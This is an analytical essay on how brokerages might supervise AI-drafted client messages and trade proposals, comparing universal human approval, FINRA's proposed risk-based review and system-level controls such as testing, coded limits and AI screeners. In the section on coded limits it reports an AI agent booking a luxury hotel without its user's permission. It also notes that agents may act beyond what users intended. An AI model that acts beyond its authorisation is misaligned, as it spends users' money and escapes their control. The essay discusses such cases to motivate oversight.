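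Approval has to be a deliberate act by an identified person. If nobody responds, the item stays locked, and the system has no button for approving a batch unread. When the adviser is on leave, a named deputy approves under the deputy's own login. The system can tie the approval to the exact item by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message text or the trade order. It computes the hash at approval and again just before release, and blocks the item if the two differ. Trade approvals also need an expiry time, because a decision based on Monday's prices may make no sense on Wednesday.

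Finally, the firm stores the prompt, the original draft, every edited version, the approver's name, the time, and the item as sent. NASAA supports part of this. It wants firms to keep both the customer's question and the AI's answer whenever a chatbot replies, and would consider either one alone an incomplete record, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It also opposes letting firms replace any call records they have to keep with AI-generated summaries or transcripts.

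The firm can also use stored versions to see how often advisers change the drafts. An adviser who has approved 400 drafts without changing a word may have an excellent tool or may have stopped reading, and the firm should find out which.

### The arguments for it

The law already holds the firm responsible for what it sends and trades, but that does not settle which person within the firm is responsible. If a client receives a message promising that her portfolio will recover before she retires, the adviser can blame the software team, which can blame the vendor. A recorded approval lets the firm identify one person who approved the message and could have stopped it. The approval is a check only if that person had the time, information and authority to refuse.

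Requiring approval for every item also means a firm can catch problems before they harm clients. PIABA describes cases of "selling away", where brokers sell investments outside the firm's supervision. Some of these brokers discussed it openly from their firm-approved email addresses, and their firms missed it for years, or altogether, because they never looked at the emails. The cases come from lawyers for harmed investors, so they are evidence that this happens but not of how often. They also support only approval by a second person, since a dishonest adviser would have approved his own emails. The adviser's own review may be enough to catch honest mistakes, and catching a bad trade before execution spares the client the cost of reversing it.

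Delay can also do harm. A frightened client who hears nothing for two days may sell everything. But under the strict rule, her adviser can still phone her or write her two sentences without the tool.

A uniform rule is also easy to examine. An examiner compares the list of AI-drafted items the firm released with the list of its approvals, and every released item must match an earlier approval of the same version. Any item without a match is a breach, even if the firm considered it low-risk. But a match doesn't prove that anyone read the item. NASAA reports that state examiners regularly find firms treating the review of supervisory reports as a "check-the-box function". NASAA was arguing for closer supervision, but its finding is also a problem for the strict position, because firms can often satisfy an easily examined rule on paper without a real review.

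The most distinctive argument for human approval of every item is that it does not depend on the firm's own estimate of risk. Under a risk-based rule, the firm decides which items can go out unread, and it saves money each time it decides that one can. Its mistakes are also hard to discover, because nobody reads the items it classed as safe before they go out. PIABA raised a similar concern about loosening the guidelines on negative consent, warning that a principles-based approach, adopted in the name of flexibility, could allow inadequate notice periods and ambiguous explanations.

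The same distrust appeared in 2026 over a different change to Rule 2210, one that lets brokerages show clients projected investment performance. NASAA (2026) contrasted the change with an earlier, narrower proposal. NASAA refused to support it without better guardrails "incorporated into the text of the rule", according to its letter as quoted in FindKnowDo's *NASAA Calls for Stronger Investor Protections in FINRA Communications Rule Proposal*. PIABA (2026) objected that brokerages' business concerns must not take precedence over investor protection.

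The SEC approved the change anyway on October 15, 2026, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. Firms must write policies to ensure that a projection is relevant to the likely finances and objectives of its intended audience, which FINRA expects to be mainly institutions and other sophisticated investors. The change affects the reviewer's job, even though the dispute over it didn't require anyone to take a position on approving messages before they go out. A draft containing a projected return may now be lawful for one client and not for another, and supporters of universal approval would want a person to decide each time.

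State regulators have been less specific in public about pre-use approval. Three days after FINRA's comment period closed, *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026) reported that a coalition of them had urged FINRA to monitor more closely how brokerages use social media and AI to communicate with the public. Closer monitoring could mean approval beforehand or better surveillance afterwards, so the request is consistent with requiring human approval of every item but does not call for it.

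### When there is too much to read

The main objection to approving every item is volume. A language model drafts an email in seconds, but a person takes as long to read one as before. Matt Collins, commenting on FINRA's proposal, says representatives and third parties can create a large volume of content relative to the number of staff who review advertising. Sean Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, argues against uniform pre-use review of all content and would assign reviewers where they protect investors most. He would benefit from having less to review, but he is also well placed to judge the workload.

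Requiring approval of every item adds the cost of hiring reviewers and can also make their reviews less careful. A principal with 300 drafts to clear by the end of the day will skim them, and after a week of drafts without errors she may barely look. The firm then has 300 approvals on file but possibly less protection than if she had read 30 of the drafts closely. Her colleagues may also take less care with their own drafts because they believe someone else is checking.

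One reply is to limit the number of drafts to what people can review. The firm works out how many items a reviewer can read properly in a day, and the software stops drafting when the queue is full. At two minutes each, 300 emails would take ten hours, so the firm would need more reviewers or fewer emails. It could send all 300 clients the same letter, which the principal reads once, and have advisers phone the clients who need more. This is a good answer for market commentary, because clients gain little from 300 rewordings of the same four paragraphs.

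With a cap, someone must decide which drafts get written first. The sensible way to decide is by need or risk, so the firm is still selecting by risk, but at an earlier stage. Items at the bottom of the list then go unsent instead of being sent without review. That is usually the safer failure for emails. It is less clear for trades, because a client whose shares have drifted far above her permitted range remains exposed while the proposal to sell waits in the queue.

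The other reply is to give reviewers better tools. The review screen can mark figures that have no source, highlight wording that sounds like a promise or a recommendation, and show only the changes to a paragraph the principal has already approved. The firm can also add known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

These tools save time, but they also draw reviewers' attention to the marked sentences, making an error in an unmarked one easier to miss. If a tool marks too much, reviewers learn to dismiss its warnings. Similarly, NASAA reports that some firms have told state regulators they fear AI fraud detection could flag legitimate transactions. The more a reviewer relies on the highlighting, the more the firm depends on a machine's estimate of risk, a dependence that universal approval was supposed to avoid.

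### The facts it depends on

Whether universal approval is worthwhile depends first on what share of errors reviewers catch at realistic volumes. A reviewer who catches most errors in ten drafts on a quiet afternoon may catch a much smaller share by the three-hundredth draft of the week. The argument from responsibility also assumes that people read more carefully when their name is on the approval.

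The case for reading every item also depends on where the serious errors occur. Reading everything adds little if nearly all of them are in items a firm can identify beforehand, such as drafts that name a security or proposals that change a client's target, but the case is much stronger if they often turn up in routine messages that reassure clients. A firm that reads only the items it considers risky will struggle to tell which is true, so it would also have to read a random sample of the others.

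Waiting for approval also causes problems. The firm won't see them in its approval records unless it also tracks the replies that went out too late and the accounts that stayed outside their permitted range while a proposal awaited approval.

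## The case for choosing what to review by risk

A principal who reviews 300 drafts for two minutes each could use the same ten hours to review the 30 most likely to do damage for twenty minutes each. Supporters of risk-based review think the second approach protects clients better. The firm ranks AI outputs by how likely an error is and how much harm it could do, assigns reviewers to the highest-ranked items, and sends the rest out with lighter checks, though it remains responsible for every output.

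### What FINRA has proposed

FINRA wants to move its rule on mass messages in this direction. Published on July 9, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) contains a proposal to end the general requirement that a principal approve each retail communication before its first use. Each brokerage would instead write procedures, suited to its business, size and structure, to determine which categories of retail communications still need pre-use approval. The procedures would have to be "reasonably designed" to ensure that messages meet the content standards, which would stay as they are. In writing them, a firm should weigh at least eight factors:

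1. the nature and complexity of the product or service, and how familiar the firm or its adviser is with it
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including people who were paid to contribute or who endorsed or approved it
3. whether it makes a recommendation or otherwise promotes the firm's products or services
4. whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party
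5. whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or individual
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
7. the medium and the method of distribution
8. any history of problems that the firm's own reviews or a regulator's reviews have found with particular products, services or methods

FINRA does not weight these factors, and for some of them it does not say whether they raise or lower risk. Tailoring a message to one client, for example, may make it safer because it fits her circumstances, or riskier because she will read it as advice. Tailoring also makes a message more likely to count as a recommendation under Regulation Best Interest, so a cautious firm would treat it as a reason for more review.

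A firm that decides not to review every retail communication before use would have to train its staff in its procedures, document the training, and use surveillance and follow-up to ensure that staff comply. It would also have to keep evidence that it has put the procedures into practice and show it to FINRA on request. A firm could still approve everything beforehand if it found that cheaper or more suitable. Research reports for retail investors would still require a principal's review.

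The proposal would also simplify the rule for retail communications that recommend securities. At present, such a message must have a reasonable basis and disclose certain facts, such as whether the person who prepared it has a financial interest in the security. FINRA would remove these requirements and rely on its general requirement that messages be fair and balanced. Regulation Best Interest would still apply to any recommendation to a retail customer.

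FINRA's proposal would not change the rules for an email to a single client, and it does not cover trades. Connors, Leon and colleagues (2026) point out in *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210* that correspondence already has a flexible, risk-based standard.

The rule change is also still only a proposal. Comments closed on September 11, 2026, and FINRA does not appear to have filed it with the SEC by late November, although FINRA (2026) had listed the communications rule among its current priorities in June. The SEC still has to review the change, and Connors and colleagues note that FINRA may revise it first. FINRA has some reason to do so, because state regulators want closer monitoring of AI communications, as Corso reported in September. In October, the SEC approved a separate rule change on projected performance. For now, a principal must still approve a market update to 400 clients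 unless an exception applies.

### From factors to thresholds

Software cannot route a draft using only a list of factors, so a firm has to turn the factors into review thresholds, which can be scores or rules.

A firm might score each draft from 0 to 2 on each of the eight factors and send any draft with 6 or more points to a principal. A market update for 400 clients might get 2 points for performance data, 2 for wide distribution, 1 for a line about the firm's own portfolios and 1 because a language model wrote it, so it would go to the principal. A letter recommending that one client move to 75 percent shares would get 2 points for the recommendation and 2 for tailoring. If an experienced adviser wrote it about plain index funds, it might stay at 4 points and go out without a principal's review, even though it could cost the client far more than the market update.

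When a score adds up points, several harmless features can outweigh one dangerous one. A rule can avoid this by sending every draft that proposes a change to a client's investment mix to a principal, whatever else the draft contains. Rules are easy to explain to an examiner, but they can be too literal. A rule that looks for the names of securities would miss "This is a good moment to add to shares." The sensible approach is to use a short list of rules for items that a person must always see and a score to rank the rest.

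A person or software must also read each draft to classify its risk. Collins, in *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, asks whether a firm that produces a large volume of content must review every item to determine its risk or may rely on a documented sampling method. FINRA has not answered. Having staff read every draft to classify it would save no work, so in practice software will do most of the sorting.

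That software then becomes one of the firm's most important controls. If it misclassifies a recommendation as a greeting, no reviewer will see the draft. NASAA warned in 2025 about firms using technology that they do not fully understand, vet and test, and the warning applies to the sorting tool as much as to the drafting tool. In *Jaime Arroyave Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Arroyave, who used to run compliance technology at a brokerage, calls for documented validation of such tools, a record of which model version assessed each message, and monitoring for drift, false alarms and misses. He also wants clear thresholds for passing a message to a person, and a named human who is accountable.

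Arroyave would send slang, sarcasm and other context-dependent language to a qualified person by default, because he believes current models misread it. He offers no test results, but the principle of sending doubtful items to a higher level of review is sound for any draft the software can't classify with confidence. He also points out that software can't assess a message the firm never captured, which is a problem when advisers draft in personal ChatGPT accounts.

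Once a draft has a classification, the firm needs to specify four more things:

- **The level of review.** A draft may need no check before release, a check by the adviser, or approval by a principal or specialist.
- **The time limit.** If the reviewer doesn't act in time, the item goes to a named deputy. It should never go out by default, or a busy week would switch the review off.
- **Escalation.** A reviewer who is unsure, or who disagrees with the adviser, needs someone more senior to ask, and the adviser must not be able to resubmit the same draft to a more lenient colleague.
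- **Later sampling.** A person reads a random share of the items that went out unchecked. When these samples turn up errors, the category moves to a higher level of review, which is how the eighth factor, a history of problems, would work in practice.

The random sample is the main answer to the objection that a firm never learns about mistakes in items it classed as safe. FINRA's "surveillance and follow-up" could include such a sample, but the proposal does not specify one.

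### Six messages

The table shows how a US brokerage might route six AI-drafted messages. The time limits are illustrative, and other firms could reasonably choose differently.

| Message | Main reason for the route | Check before sending | Time limit | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday note | Fixed wording that never mentions money | None, if the wording is unchanged | None | Small random sample |
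| Meeting summary | Records what the client said and asked for | Adviser who attended, against the transcript | Two working days | Random sample against transcripts |
| Market update to 400 clients | Wide distribution | A principal, once | One working day | Clients' replies and complaints |
| Performance comment | Figures and comparisons | Software recalculates the figures, then the adviser; a principal for comparisons or projections | One working day | Larger random sample |
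| Tax suggestion | A sale with tax consequences | Adviser, then a tax specialist | Two working days, less near year-end | Whether the trade matched the suggestion |
| Letter recommending the 75/25 portfolio | A new target mix | A principal, after the trade proposal passes its tests | One day, then new prices and a new check | Every letter |

A birthday note is safe only if it contains nothing beyond the greeting. A model with access to the client file may add a line about the client's retirement date or the recent fall in shares. The firm can lock the template and send any draft that departs from it to the adviser. Without that lock, the note's risk category reflects what the adviser asked for, which may differ from what the model wrote.

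An error in the meeting summary can affect later proposals, even though the summary looks like routine administration. If it records a greater appetite for risk than the client expressed, her risk profile may change, and later proposals will pass tests they should fail. A firm could therefore require the client to confirm any sentence about risk, goals or instructions before it changes her profile.

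A performance comment such as "Your portfolio is up 7 percent this year, ahead of the market" contains two claims. Software can recalculate the 7 percent from the firm's records, but a person has to judge "ahead of the market" because it depends on which market the adviser chooses and whether the figure is after fees. A forecast needs even more care because Rule 2210 generally prohibits projections and any implication that past performance will recur. Under the exception that the SEC approved in October, a firm must have policies on a projection's intended audience. *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains that the firm must also disclose the projection's assumptions and risks and record its source. The exception does not cover back-tested performance, meaning the results a strategy would have had in the past. A review threshold for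 projections should therefore also cover back-tested results, and both should go to a reviewer who can tell them apart.

None of FINRA's eight factors covers tax, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a firm can add its own. Suppose a draft email suggests that a client sell a fund at a loss before the end of the year to offset gains elsewhere. In the United States, she generally can't use the loss right away if she buys substantially the same security within 30 days before or after the sale. Automatic rebalancing in another of her accounts could make such a purchase. An adviser reading only the email would have no reason to notice, so the review screen has to show the household's other accounts and pending trades.

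The letter recommending 75 percent shares is the most dangerous of the six, yet the current rule does not require anyone to approve it before it goes out, because it is correspondence, while the market update is a retail communication. A limit based on the number of recipients is a reasonable guide to how many people an error would reach, but a poor guide to how much each of them would lose. This is a good argument for basing thresholds on content, but it supports adding review to some correspondence as well as removing it from some mass messages, which is all FINRA's proposal does.

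Clients won't wait a day for a reply from a live assistant, so the firm has to apply the threshold to the question, before the assistant answers. The assistant can answer "What is my balance?" immediately from the firm's records, while "Should I sell?" goes to an adviser. FINRA asks separately what trouble firms have in supervising and archiving the first kind of message, which includes balances, order updates and price alerts that systems generate without human involvement. The difficult cases are conversations that start with one kind of question and move to the other. A client who asks for her balance and then writes "that's less than I need, isn't it?" has asked for advice without using any word that a simple filter would catch.

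### Four hundred versions of one email

An adviser team could ask a model to write 400 individual emails about the same market fall instead of one update. Under the current rule, whether a principal must approve the emails depends on whether they count as 400 items of correspondence or one retail communication.

The rule, as reproduced in Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Amendments To Rule 2210*, counts the retail investors to whom a firm has "distributed or made available" a written communication. Read literally, it treats each of the 400 emails as correspondence because each reached one person. This reading is strongest when the emails differ in substance, for example when one discusses a client's planned house purchase and another a client's pension.

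The case for treating the 400 messages as one communication is that they share a source. If the prompt has the market falling 10 percent when it fell 12, all 400 clients get the wrong figure, just as they would from a single newsletter. And if rewording turned a retail communication into correspondence, a firm could avoid pre-use approval for any mass message by asking the model to paraphrase it. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, writes that the category of an AI output depends on audience and distribution, but this does little to resolve the dispute over what counts as one output.

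A workable test is to remove the names, holdings and stylistic differences from the emails and see what is left. If every email still contains the same market claims and advice to stay invested, the firm should treat the emails as one retail communication. If little is left, they are probably correspondence. This is a cautious interpretation, and FINRA has not endorsed it.

For a firm that accepts it, approving the prompt is probably not enough, because the rule requires approval of each retail communication and a model can produce something the prompt did not ask for. Reading all 400 emails at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours. It is easier for the principal to approve fixed paragraphs about the market once, for the software to insert them unchanged, and for each adviser to check the personal paragraph that the model adds. Reading only a sample of 400 freely written emails would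 probably reveal a mistake in the prompt, since every email would contain it, but could easily miss an invented fact in one of them.

The definition also counts recipients over 30 days, so if a chat assistant gives 26 clients nearly the same answer to the same question in a month, the firm may have issued a retail communication without anyone noticing. Under the proposed rule, the category would matter less because the firm could decide for itself which retail communications need approval before use, but it would still affect which messages the firm has to file with FINRA.

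### Routing trades by the test they fail

For rebalancing proposals, the tests against the client's risk profile already provide most of the thresholds for review. The firm needs to decide who gets the proposal after each kind of failure, because the person who can fix a tax problem may have no authority to change the target asset mix.

The software first checks for missing or expired client data, which would make the other results meaningless. If it finds a problem, it blocks the proposal and sends the adviser a request to update the record. A proposal outside the permitted range goes to a portfolio reviewer. If a proposal breaches the client's loss limit or would only make sense with a different profile, it goes to her adviser and a principal together, and no trade can follow until someone has talked to her. Proposals that fail the liquidity test also go to the adviser, who knows when the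 client will need the money. Those that fail the tax or turnover tests go to a specialist who can see the whole household and the past year's trades.

Recommendations that concentrate a client's portfolio need a principal's review. Firms can expect questions about concentration, and a firm without a written limit would have a hard time answering them. InvestmentNews' *FINRA puts structured product supervision under the microscope* describes a FINRA inquiry into structured notes, which are debt securities whose returns depend on another asset. FINRA has asked a group of brokerages how they categorised these and other complex products for supervision, and what concentration limits they placed on recommendations between 2022 and 2025.

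A proposal that fails several tests should go to the most senior of the reviewers involved. The 75/25 proposal fails both the range test and the loss test, so it goes to the adviser and a principal. If it went to the portfolio reviewer first, they might settle for the quick fix of trimming it to the top of the range.

A proposal that passes every test and only returns the portfolio to its existing target is the best candidate for release without prior review, with a random sample reviewed afterwards. The client must still approve it in a non-discretionary account, and in a discretionary brokerage account a supervisor must still promptly approve each order. This category matters most in a crash. If shares fall 20 percent and bonds stay flat, a 60/40 portfolio moves to about 54.5 percent shares, just outside a range of 55 to 65, and every client who was on target crosses the limit on the same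 day. A firm that has staff review all of their proposals before release will have its longest queue when prices are moving fastest.

Time limits for review should therefore depend on the harm from waiting. A client who is half a percentage point outside her target range can wait a week. If a client's shares have risen so much that a plausible fall would exceed her loss limit, her case needs a decision the same day, even if the software has proposed nothing.

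### Why the industry supports it

Brokerages were asking for this approach before FINRA proposed it. In June 2025 the Financial Services Institute, a trade association, urged FINRA to move towards risk-based advertising review and to bring its rule closer to the SEC's Marketing Rule. In its letter, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025), the institute complained that many firms registered as both brokerages and advisers face additional advertising review for messages about their advisory services. The complaint has some merit, because two clients could receive the same market update from the same firm and only one copy would need a principal's approval.

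Others base their argument on how reviewers spend their time. In *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Mannello writes from experience that the current rule often requires the same level of review for messages with very different risks to investors. He would concentrate review on recommendations, performance information, complex products and promotional claims. The International Council for Derivative Trading, which issues professional credentials, makes a similar comparison between a scheduled market commentary and a solicitation for a complex product (ICFDT, 2026). In FINRA's own filing records, some kinds of messages break its rules much more often than others.

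FINRA expects firms with many retail communications to gain most from the change, because they could spread the cost of writing procedures, training staff and running surveillance over more messages. It acknowledges that small firms may struggle with the initial work, though it thinks their burden could fall later. It also concedes that oversight of some communications may decrease, but does not expect "any material loss of investor protections". FINRA does not estimate how many harmful messages principals now stop before release, which would be the best evidence for or against that expectation.

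Arroyave thinks FINRA has underestimated the costs, because capturing messages from every platform costs firms more than reviewing them. If he is right, reviewing fewer messages may save less than supporters hope, since a firm still has to capture the low-risk ones.

Even supporters doubt that firms can apply every factor. ICFDT objects to the second one, the qualifications of the preparer. It argues that supervisors can judge preparers only by their registration status, their own claims and a general impression, so firms will copy the factor into their manuals and then ignore it. For AI-generated messages, it wants FINRA to apply the factor to the person who validated the text and to require a record of who that was. ICFDT discloses that it would benefit from a rule that gives weight to credentials. Its point about AI still holds, because a language model has no qualifications to assess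 and the employee who typed the prompt may have contributed very little.

ICFDT says a reviewer can determine the other seven factors by inspection. This is too confident, because whether a message makes a recommendation often depends on what the client asked and what she already owns, and the text alone may not show either.

### What counts as reasonable

Supporters of the proposal most often complain that it relies on procedures being "reasonably designed" without defining the term. Arroyave asks, "Reasonable according to whom?" and lists an examiner, a chief compliance officer, outside counsel and a software vendor as candidates. He fears that firms acting in good faith will build very different systems and learn FINRA's preferred interpretation only when it takes action against them. Collins wants examination scenarios, practical examples and answers to common questions, including for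 messages written with help from generative AI and messages based on approved templates.

Today a brokerage knows it has met the approval requirement if it can show that a principal approved the message. Connors and colleagues warn that under the proposal, compliance would depend on whether the firm had developed and implemented a reasonable framework. A firm could read fewer messages but face more legal uncertainty, which may lead cautious firms to keep approving every message.

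FINRA's case for flexibility is that firms differ and technology changes. A single list of required checks would suit neither a brokerage with ten advisers who send a monthly letter nor one whose software writes thousands of emails a day. FINRA can also cite its social media guidance, which requires approval before use for static posts but not for interactive ones. Platforms later changed so that the same post could be both, and FINRA now proposes to drop the distinction. A precise rule written in 2026 about AI drafts could become outdated in the same way.

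This is a strong argument against writing detailed thresholds into the rule, but not against publishing examples. FINRA can revise guidance more easily than a rule, and it has asked commenters what guidance to add. Even a few worked cases would help. For example, FINRA could say whether the 400 individually worded emails are one communication, and describe a sample it would consider adequate and one it would not. Some firms would copy the examples without thinking about their own business, but without them those firms would probably copy a vendor's template.

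Arroyave also asks for a safe harbour, a guarantee against penalties, for firms that carefully vet and monitor the vendors who capture their messages. This is harder to justify, because clients could lose protection when a vendor's system fails, and the firm would have less reason to look for a better one. According to National Law Review, FINRA did not recommend safe harbours when it changed its rule on projected performance, but said it would consider further guidance. Firms that want certainty about AI drafts are more likely to get examples than a safe harbour.

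## The case for controlling the system instead of each output

If one language model drafts ten thousand emails, a single fault in its instructions or data can affect thousands of them. A principal who reads one of those emails learns little about the rest. On this view, the firm should supervise the model, because an untested model is a greater danger than any single message.

A firm can review every output, or select outputs by risk, and still not know how often its tool drafts messages that promise a recovery. Supporters of system control think the debate between those two approaches overlooks this. They would have the firm test the tool before use, monitor it afterwards, send the most consequential outputs to a person, and have people outside the business that uses the tool challenge it.

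### Testing, monitoring and the human part

The firm first writes test cases based on the content standards its messages must meet. For the drafting tool, these might include a frightened client near retirement, a client with a complaint, and one who asks whether a fund will recover. Staff check each draft for forbidden promises, misleading performance claims and missing risk warnings. They must run each case several times because the tool's answers vary. The firm also records what the tool does badly, such as answering tax questions, so that nobody later uses it for those tasks.

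A clean test result is stronger evidence when the test includes more drafts. If 300 test drafts contain no serious error, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 percent (roughly 3 divided by the number of drafts). At a 1 percent error rate, 10,000 emails would still include about 100 with serious errors. Reducing that upper limit to 10 emails takes about 3,000 clean drafts, and these estimates hold only if the test cases resemble what clients really write.

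The firm then monitors live output for the same failures, since a vendor may update the model and advisers may change their prompts. It has to decide beforehand what result would make it act. For instance, it might decide that if more than 2 in 1,000 sampled drafts promise a return, the tool will send only drafts an adviser has read until someone finds the cause.

When a firm controls the system, reviewers still read messages that make performance claims or discuss complex products, and the firm samples the rest. Many drafts would therefore take the same route as under the risk-based review in FINRA's Notice 26-14, but the firm would need test results to justify releasing a type of message unread. Under risk-based review, it could release birthday notes unread because they seem harmless. Requiring test results is an improvement because otherwise a firm could relabel its existing practice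 as risk-based.

### What the banking guidance covers

Banks already use this kind of control, called model risk management, and supporters want wealth managers to adopt it. Three federal banking agencies issued the current US guidance, SR 26-2, on April 17, 2026. It replaces SR 11-7, issued in 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Model risk is the potential for financial harm from a model, including from decisions people base on its output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* bases the amount of scrutiny on the model's purpose and on its exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolios the model affects. A rebalancing model that covers 20,000 clients would therefore need more scrutiny than the same model in a 20-client trial.

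To validate a model, a bank first examines whether the model's design and assumptions make sense. It then compares the outputs with what happened, and keeps monitoring the model as products, clients and markets change. For a rebalancing model, validators might ask why it treats a fall in share prices as a reason to buy, compare its volatility forecasts with later volatility, and recheck it after a crash.

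The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to force a change. An analyst who finds that the drafting tool invents performance figures but can't delay its launch doesn't provide effective challenge.

SR 26-2 does not cover the language model that drafts the email, so it is not a ready-made standard for AI drafts. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing text) because they are new and changing quickly. The definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which excludes a program that only checks whether a trade stays within the permitted range. The guidance could cover a rebalancing model that forecasts returns, provided the model contains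 no generative AI.

The guidance is also written for banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets. Many wealth managers are not banks, although those in a large banking group may have colleagues who already work this way. Supervisors cannot enforce the guidance directly and do not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they may still act on a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

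The guidance is also less strict about independent validation than some of its admirers suggest. Validation "generally" comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it limits or closely monitors the model. The quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, regardless of where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

Bank regulators plan a separate request for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's consultancy paper *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026). For now, a wealth manager that applies model risk management to AI drafts does so by choice and can't tell an examiner that bank regulators have endorsed that use.

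Most of the method should still apply, but text is harder to check against outcomes. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with the loans that later defaulted, but a reassuring email has no comparable outcome to measure. People therefore have to label drafts as good or bad, and if they miss subtle recommendations, the test results will overstate how well the tool performs.

### What FINRA says about the tools

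FINRA's 2026 oversight report is more directly relevant to brokerages and includes generative AI as a new topic area. In the practices it describes, as summarised by the law firm Goodwin (2026), firms formally review and approve each use, with business and technology experts involved. They test models for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, then monitor prompts, responses and outputs.

Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA gave much more detail on monitoring than it had a year earlier. The practices now include logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and checking regularly for errors or bias. The same list includes human-in-the-loop review, so FINRA treats system controls as something firms use alongside human review, and its report gives little support for dropping human review.

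Without a record of which model version drafted each email, a firm can struggle to investigate a complaint. Suppose a client complains in March about an email she received in January, and the vendor replaced the model in February. If the firm reruns the prompt and gets a harmless answer, it has tested only the new model and learned nothing about the old one. With a version record, it can at least find every other email the old model drafted and check for the same fault.

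The report also covers AI agents. Deschamps Marquis, a lawyer, points to the risk that an agent will act beyond what its user intended, and notes that FINRA encourages supervisory frameworks specific to agents. The consultancy iason adds in a summary that an agent's scope may gradually expand and its actions may be hard to audit. It lists restricted access, tracking of the agent's actions and defined guardrails as controls.

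None of this is a new rule, but FINRA's 2026 examinations will follow the report's themes, according to GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI*. FINRA also repeats in the report that firms must oversee their vendors, which matters because many wealth managers will buy these tools rather than build them. In its guidance on bank models, the Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may refuse to share its code or data, but it still expects the bank to understand the product and check its results. A brokerage with ten advisers can run its own test messages through a vendor's tool, but it may have nobody independent to assess the results.

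Vendors supply some system-level controls. Anthropic's ready-made agents for financial firms, which ABA Banking Journal described in May, can come with separate permissions for each tool and a log of every tool call and decision for compliance staff to inspect. The log helps a firm reconstruct what an agent did, but someone still has to judge whether the agent's actions were appropriate.

### Limits written in code

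A model may misread or ignore an instruction in its prompt, such as "do not place trades", whereas a limit in code removes its ability to place them. Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents* reports a small example from outside wealth management. Ilan Zerbib, founder of the startup Sapiom, asked his agent to help him find a hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury property without his permission. The financial app OnePay has "spend pockets" that cap what an agent can do, and the software company Browserbase is building controls that would let an agent browse a website but not buy anything.

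A coded range check would apply the same idea to the 75/25 trade, proposed for the client whose permitted range is 55 to 65 percent in shares. Before an order can reach the market, a short program with no AI in it does the following:

1. It reads the client's range from the firm's own record, which the AI tool has no permission to edit.
2. It adds the proposed purchase, and any orders already pending, to her current shares: $480,000 plus $120,000 makes $600,000.
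3. It divides by the $800,000 portfolio and gets 75 percent.
4. It compares 75 with the upper limit of 65 and refuses the order.

The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the tool's rationale is. Including pending orders also stops the tool from making the same move in small steps. If it splits the move into five trades of 3 points each, the first takes her to 63 percent and passes, but the second would take her to 66 percent and fails. A program that ignored pending orders would measure each trade from 60 percent and pass all five.

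The check needs a second condition to handle some sales. Suppose her shares had risen to 70 percent, and her adviser wanted to sell in two stages for tax reasons. The first sale, down to 67 percent, would leave her outside the range but closer to her target. If the check tested only the range, it would block that sale and keep her at 70 percent. It should block a trade only if the trade ends outside the range and takes the portfolio no closer to its target.

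An error in even a few lines of code can affect every client at once. If one database stores the 75/25 mix's estimated loss of 27.5 percent as 0.275 and another stores the client's loss limit as 25, the program compares 0.275 with 25 and passes every proposal. Testers therefore have to run the check on trades that should fail, including ones just past the limit and ones with a missing risk profile. Even a well-written range check can't establish whether 60 percent was the right target for the client.

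Arca, a US advisory firm built around AI, says it sets hard limits on what its agents can do. Its lead AI engineer, Aman Singh, explains in Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People* that agents do most of the background work, on tasks that can last up to ten days with many handoffs. They analyse and propose, while a human adviser handles trades and any other movement of money. "All of our safety restrictions are fully deterministic," Singh says, meaning that fixed code, rather than the model, enforces them. Neely's *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* (2026) reports from the same interview that agents also can't liquidate assets or write to the client.

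These are the company's own claims, and nobody outside it seems to have verified them. Even if they are accurate, Singh describes a mixture of the positions. Arca's code forbids agents to trade, so every trade still depends on a person, much as it would under universal approval. A firm whose code let agents trade freely within the permitted range would rely on the system far more.

Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, admires the hard boundary because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention at the end of a long day. But he objects that whoever prepares a decision also shapes it. At the end of a ten-day task, the adviser receives a finished plan for which the agent has already selected the evidence and ranked the options. If the agent never raises a problem, she may not know there was a decision to make. He also asks how junior advisers will learn to recognise a bad plan if agents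 do all the groundwork.

Limits on an agent's actions don't answer the objection about problems the agent never raises. A separate scheduled check of every account would catch a portfolio outside its target range, but not an option the agent considered and dropped.

### Using AI to check AI drafts

Messages are harder to limit in code than trades. A program can stop a tool from sending messages or insert figures directly from the firm's records, but no simple comparison will find a misleading sentence. Firms can instead use a second model to screen all ten thousand drafts, which is more than a principal can read. The model receives each draft with the client's records and a list of the content standards, then either passes the draft or flags it for a person and gives a reason.

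Suppose 100 of 10,000 drafts contain a serious error, and the screener catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good drafts. People then review 585 drafts, 90 of which have serious errors, and 10 drafts with serious errors go out unreviewed. That would save a lot of reading time, but the firm can trust those rates only if it has measured them. The screener needs its own test set, with planted errors and harmless drafts that look suspicious, and its own version record.

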